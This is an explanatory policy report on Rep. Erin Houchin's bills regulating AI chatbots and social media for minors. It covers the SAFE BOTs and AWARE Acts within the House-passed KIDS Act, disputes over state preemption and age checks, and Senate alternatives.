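On the Broadband Breakfast webcast, Houchin said that chatbots should not act as therapists, doctors or advisers, especially with minors. She also wanted AI systems to tell users that they are not talking to a person. According to her office, her other demands include crisis hotline information when a minor brings up suicide, prompts to take a break, and policies to keep minors away from sexual content, gambling and illegal drugs.

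These rules cover how a company treats young customers. They would not limit how powerful an AI system a company may build or what it may offer adults in general. Her position on AI is therefore fairly narrow, closer to consumer protection than to broader control of the technology.

The disclosure rule also differs from labelling AI-generated content. Under Houchin's proposal, a chatbot would have to tell a minor during the conversation that it is an AI. A labelling rule would require pictures, videos and articles to be marked as AI-generated wherever they later appeared. Her statements on her chatbot bills do not call for general labelling.

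As a reason for such disclosure, Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, said on the webcast that young people often think humanlike technologies are alive and are more likely to trust what they hear from them. A notice might correct the belief that a chatbot is alive, but a child who knows it is a program can still trust it too much.

On many other issues, Houchin would give parents information or controls and let them decide. In December 2025 she said all her bills on the subject were aimed at "putting families back in control" (Rep. Erin Houchin's office, *Houchin Highlights Legislative Push to Protect Children Online*, 2025). In May 2026 she and Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed that the Surgeon General publish screen-time recommendations, but their proposal set no rules for devices or their users. She had made a similar case for parents in 2017 on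 the issue of abortions for minors.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, argued at a December 2025 committee session that companies should not "hide behind parental tools" to avoid making their products safer. He also warned that giving parents complete access to a teenager's online life could cause real harm in neglectful or abusive homes, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. Houchin would have known such homes from her casework. Her chatbot rules partly address his first objection because they impose duties on companies whether or not parents are paying attention. His second objection is harder to address with a policy built around parental control.

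Under Houchin's earlier proposal, the Reset Act, platforms could not allow accounts for anyone under 16, according to Broadband Breakfast, even if a parent thought a 15-year-old was ready. Houchin told reporters in June 2026 that she had met resistance from both sides. Some on the left worry about young people who seek advice online about LGBT issues they cannot raise with their parents, while some on the right say that raising children is the parents' job, not the state's. That same week the Trump administration made the argument about parents against a British plan for an age limit, which put Houchin at odds with her own party's president.

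### State AI laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has also divided Republicans. In May 2025 the Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into its part of the party's budget bill (Gross, *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*). The House added an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties, then passed the bill 215 to 214 (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Houchin and nearly every other House Republican voted for it. The bill also contained the party's tax cuts and much of its spending plan, so her vote is weak evidence of her views on state AI laws.

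The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had co-written the Senate's version of KOSA, proposed the amendment. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, she argued that the ban would have stopped states from protecting their citizens against AI's harms.

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy, which is close to what Houchin asked for on the webcast three months later. The House's ban would probably have blocked Illinois from enforcing that law, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. At the December hearing, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that broad preemption would end this kind of state work and lock in incomplete federal standards.

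Houchin does not appear to have said publicly whether she supported the ten-year ban for its own sake, or how far she thinks states should be allowed to go beyond federal law.

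## What would Houchin's bills on chatbots and social media do, and how far have they got?

Houchin's two chatbot bills would give families federal guidance and make companies follow a few rules for users under 17. The House passed versions of both in June 2026 as part of the KIDS Act, but the Senate has been working on its own package. Her social media bills are more ambitious and have made less progress.

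### The AWARE Act

The version of the AWARE Act (H.R. 5360) that the House passed would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to publish educational material on how minors can use chatbots safely, and would place no requirements on companies. The material would have to cover the risks and benefits of chatbots, privacy and data collection, and the best ways for parents to support safe use. The FTC would model it on Youville, one of its existing programmes.

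The bill would not require chatbot companies to show anyone the guidance or change their products in response. It would therefore help only if the FTC wrote useful guidance and parents came across it.

The text Houchin introduced in September 2025 defined a minor as someone under 18 (Congress.wiki, 2025). The House version uses 17, as does most of the KIDS Act.

### The SAFE BOTs Act

The SAFE BOTs Act (H.R. 6489), which Houchin introduced on 5 December 2025, would put duties on businesses that offer chatbots to consumers. The original wording is in Bill Sponsor's *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025). The bill would apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as to companion chatbots. It exempts websites whose chat function is incidental to their main purpose, so it probably wouldn't cover an online shop's help window.

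The bill defines a minor as anyone under 17, and a company owes its duties only to users it knows to be minors. The two versions of the bill define knowing differently. In the December text, a company had to have actual knowledge of the user's age or to have wilfully disregarded the signs. The House-passed text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), also covers a company that "should have known", so a company could break the law through carelessness. Neither version requires companies to collect age information they do not already collect.

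A company would have to tell minors that its chatbot is an AI system and not a person, both when they first use it and whenever they ask. If a minor brought up suicide, the company would have to provide details of a crisis hotline. After three hours of uninterrupted conversation, the chatbot would have to suggest a break.

The bill would also bar a chatbot from claiming to be a licensed professional, such as a doctor or therapist, unless the claim were true. This is much narrower than her earlier demand that chatbots not act as therapists at all, because a chatbot could still counsel a teenager as long as it did not claim a licence.

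Companies would need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on sexual harm, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. The December text covered sexual material, which it defined as pictures, film and other visual depictions. The House replaced that with sexual exploitation and abuse, which it defined through federal crimes such as child pornography, sex trafficking and enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity. Neither version clearly covers a chatbot that engages in text-only sexual role-play with a 14-year-old.

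Rep. Erin Houchin's office said the rule on crisis information applies when a minor mentions "suicide or self-harm", but its text refers only to suicide and suicidal thoughts. A teenager who talked about cutting herself, but not about wanting to die, might not trigger the rule.

The FTC would enforce the rules as it does its existing rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, and could seek civil penalties. State attorneys general could also sue for damages or for an order to stop the violation. They would have to notify the FTC, and they could not sue a company over a violation that the federal government was already pursuing in court. The bill does not give families a right to sue under it.

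The duties would begin a year after the bill became law. The bill would also require the National Institutes of Health to conduct a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, including loneliness, anxiety and self-harm. Companies could therefore be following the rules for about three years before Congress received the results.

### One conversation, from start to finish

If a 15-year-old boy signs up for a companion chatbot with his real date of birth, the House-passed text would apply from his first message, because the company knows his age. The company would have to tell him, in language he can understand, that he is talking to an AI system.

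Half an hour later he asks whether the chatbot is real, and it has to tell him again that it is an AI. When he describes his panic attacks, the chatbot may offer advice, but it may not say it is a licensed therapist. At half past five he writes that he has been thinking about killing himself, and the company must then give him details of a crisis hotline. It does not have to end the conversation or contact his parents.

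If he keeps talking until seven, the chatbot must advise him to take a break, but he can carry on. If he stopped for dinner at six, the three hours would presumably start again when he came back, though the text does not define an interruption. If he asks about vaping or betting, the company's policies on promoting tobacco and gambling to minors apply. Those policies need not stop him from finding information on how to avoid or reduce the harms.

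When he returns the next day, the company does not have to repeat the AI notice unless he asks, because the bill requires it at his "first interaction" with the chatbot. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, described the notice as coming at the start of a session. A notice every session would protect him better, but the wording does not clearly require one.

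The case is harder if he claimed to be 19 when he signed up. Under the December text, the company would probably have no duties to him unless it had deliberately ignored evidence of his age. Under the House text, the FTC could point to his messages about ninth-grade homework and argue that the company should have known. The bill doesn't list which clues count, so the FTC and the courts would have to decide case by case.

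### Parents, app stores and a minimum age

The Parents Over Platforms Act would reduce that uncertainty by requiring that a child's age come from a parent through the app store. A chatbot app that received this information could hardly deny knowing the user's age. The bill is not part of the KIDS Act that the House passed.

Houchin's main social media bill, the RESET Act (H.R. 6488), would originally have banned accounts for anyone under 16. On 1 September 2026 she announced that a House subcommittee had approved it as the GUARDIAN Act, with parental consent in place of the ban. A platform would need a parent's verifiable consent before it processed a child's personal data, according to her office's *Rep. Houchin Bills to Protect Children Online, Combat Scams Advance Subcommittee Markup* (2026). The parent could withdraw consent at any time, and the platform would then have to close the account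 and delete the data.

Houchin says she lacked that power when Instagram refused to delete her daughter's account. Conservatives had told her that such decisions belong to parents, and the change also addresses that objection by letting a parent say yes.

She still supports a fixed minimum age, though. She and Auchincloss introduced the 16 & Up Social Media Act the same month, and in October she still hoped to get a minimum age into a compromise after the midterm elections, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Her proposals therefore differ on who should decide whether a 15-year-old can have an account.

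### The chatbot bills in the KIDS Act

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, included both of Houchin's chatbot bills in a larger bill, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). The committee approved it on 5 March 2026 by 28 votes to 24, along party lines.

One of the main disputes was over whether the federal rules should override state law. Houchin's December text would have overridden any state law that "covers a matter" in her chatbot rules, even a stricter one. The committee's version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), would override only state chatbot laws that conflicted with hers. It would also preserve lawsuits over injuries and defective products, along with states' criminal and general consumer protection laws. Other parts of the package, such as the rules for video games, would still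 override state laws more broadly.

Guthrie and Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a compromise in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported that the revisions addressed Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws. The compromise added an update of the 1998 children's privacy law and a register of data brokers that sell minors' information, and it allowed states to give minors greater protection than the federal rules do.

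Suppose a state required chatbots to suggest a break every hour. Houchin's original bill would have overridden that law because the bill covered breaks. Under the committee's text, companies could have argued in court over whether the state's one-hour rule conflicted with the bill's three-hour one. The June text would let the state keep its law.

The House passed the revised package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, as Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026) records. Guthrie brought it up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority, and it got 11 more votes than it needed. Houchin was not among the ten members who spoke in the debate, which was mostly about social media and privacy.

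Most of her text survived. The SAFE BOTs Act became Title IV of the package, with the same disclosures, three-hour break and ban on false professional claims. The AWARE Act and the mental health study moved to a title on research and education. Democrats had won a stricter standard for what companies should know and had reversed her original position on state laws. The change on state laws matters a great deal because her bill's duties are modest, and states can now add requirements it leaves out.

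### Age checks and free speech

The main civil liberties objection is that the KIDS Act would lead companies to check everyone's age. Joe Mullin made this argument on the technology blog Techdirt three days before the House vote. He wrote that the package applies different standards to different services, and that many companies will decide the safest response is to check ages across their whole platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the Senate to reject the package. Writing for the group, McKinney (2026) described it in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging.

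NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has made related free speech arguments in lawsuits against state age-check laws. It is concerned that adults would have to identify themselves before reading or saying things that are legal.

Supporters can point out in reply that only the part on pornography sites requires age checks, and that the Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law in 2025. Under a general clause, nothing in the act requires companies to collect age information they do not already collect in the normal course of business. Another clause bars enforcement based on the viewpoint of protected speech.

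Mullin and McKinney attacked the whole package, and Mullin concentrated on its social media rules. But the argument about age checks also applies to Houchin's chatbot rules, and the June compromise made it stronger. A company that can be punished because it "should have known" a user was 15 has a good reason to check users' ages, even if the law does not require it to. Bernard also doubted how well the general clauses would fit with the rest of the package in practice.

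### The stricter GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, by contrast, is a direct alternative to the SAFE BOTs Act. Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced it in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. The age check should stop the 15-year-old in the example from signing up.

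Some bereaved families prefer the GUARD Act for that reason. A lonely teenager can ignore a hotline number or a reminder to take a break, and neither ends the child's relationship with the chatbot. But bereaved parents disagree about the House package. During the June debate, Guthrie named two mothers in the gallery, Deb Schmill and Maurine Molak, and said parents' voices had helped shape the package. Pallone acknowledged that other parents wanted Congress to go further.

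The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, has argued for Houchin's lighter approach. The best argument for it is that a ban needs a reliable way to tell children from adults, so every adult would have to prove their age to use a chatbot. A ban would also take companion chatbots away from teenagers who aren't harmed by them. Houchin's rules avoid most of these problems, but they do much less for a child who is already in trouble.

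### The duty of care and the Senate

The dispute holding up the package is mostly about social media. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors, including several mental health problems. The House version instead requires reasonable policies on violent threats, sexual exploitation, financial deception, drugs, gambling and alcohol. It also includes an explicit statement that it does not create a duty of care, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026).

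The House's KOSA section covers platforms where users mainly share content with one another, so this disagreement does not directly concern Houchin's chatbot rules. But her rules take a similar approach. They would require companies to have policies on gambling and drugs but would impose no general duty to design chatbots that don't worsen a child's depression.

Some House Democrats who voted for the package wanted it to go further. Kim Schrier of Washington, a paediatrician, called for a duty of care during the debate and hoped negotiations with the Senate would produce one. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts defended the bill as a set of protections that could survive in court. Pallone described it as "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that states could still impose a duty of care and that existing lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies could continue. According to an Axios report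 that Bernard cited, critics feared the bill would make it harder to sue over the design of social media. The text protects state law on injuries and product liability, which makes that fear harder to justify.

Blumenthal, who co-wrote the Senate's KOSA, had called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before it passed, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate's KOSA on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced four bills that day, including KOSA, and several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

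The Senate package would also require AI chatbot companies to add privacy safeguards and offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's access, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Houchin's chatbot rules contain no parental controls, which is surprising given how often she talks about putting parents in charge. A company could offer family accounts and still make all the disclosures her rules would require.

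Any final bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. In October, Roll Call reported that lawmakers had still not reached a consensus. Houchin was looking to the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.
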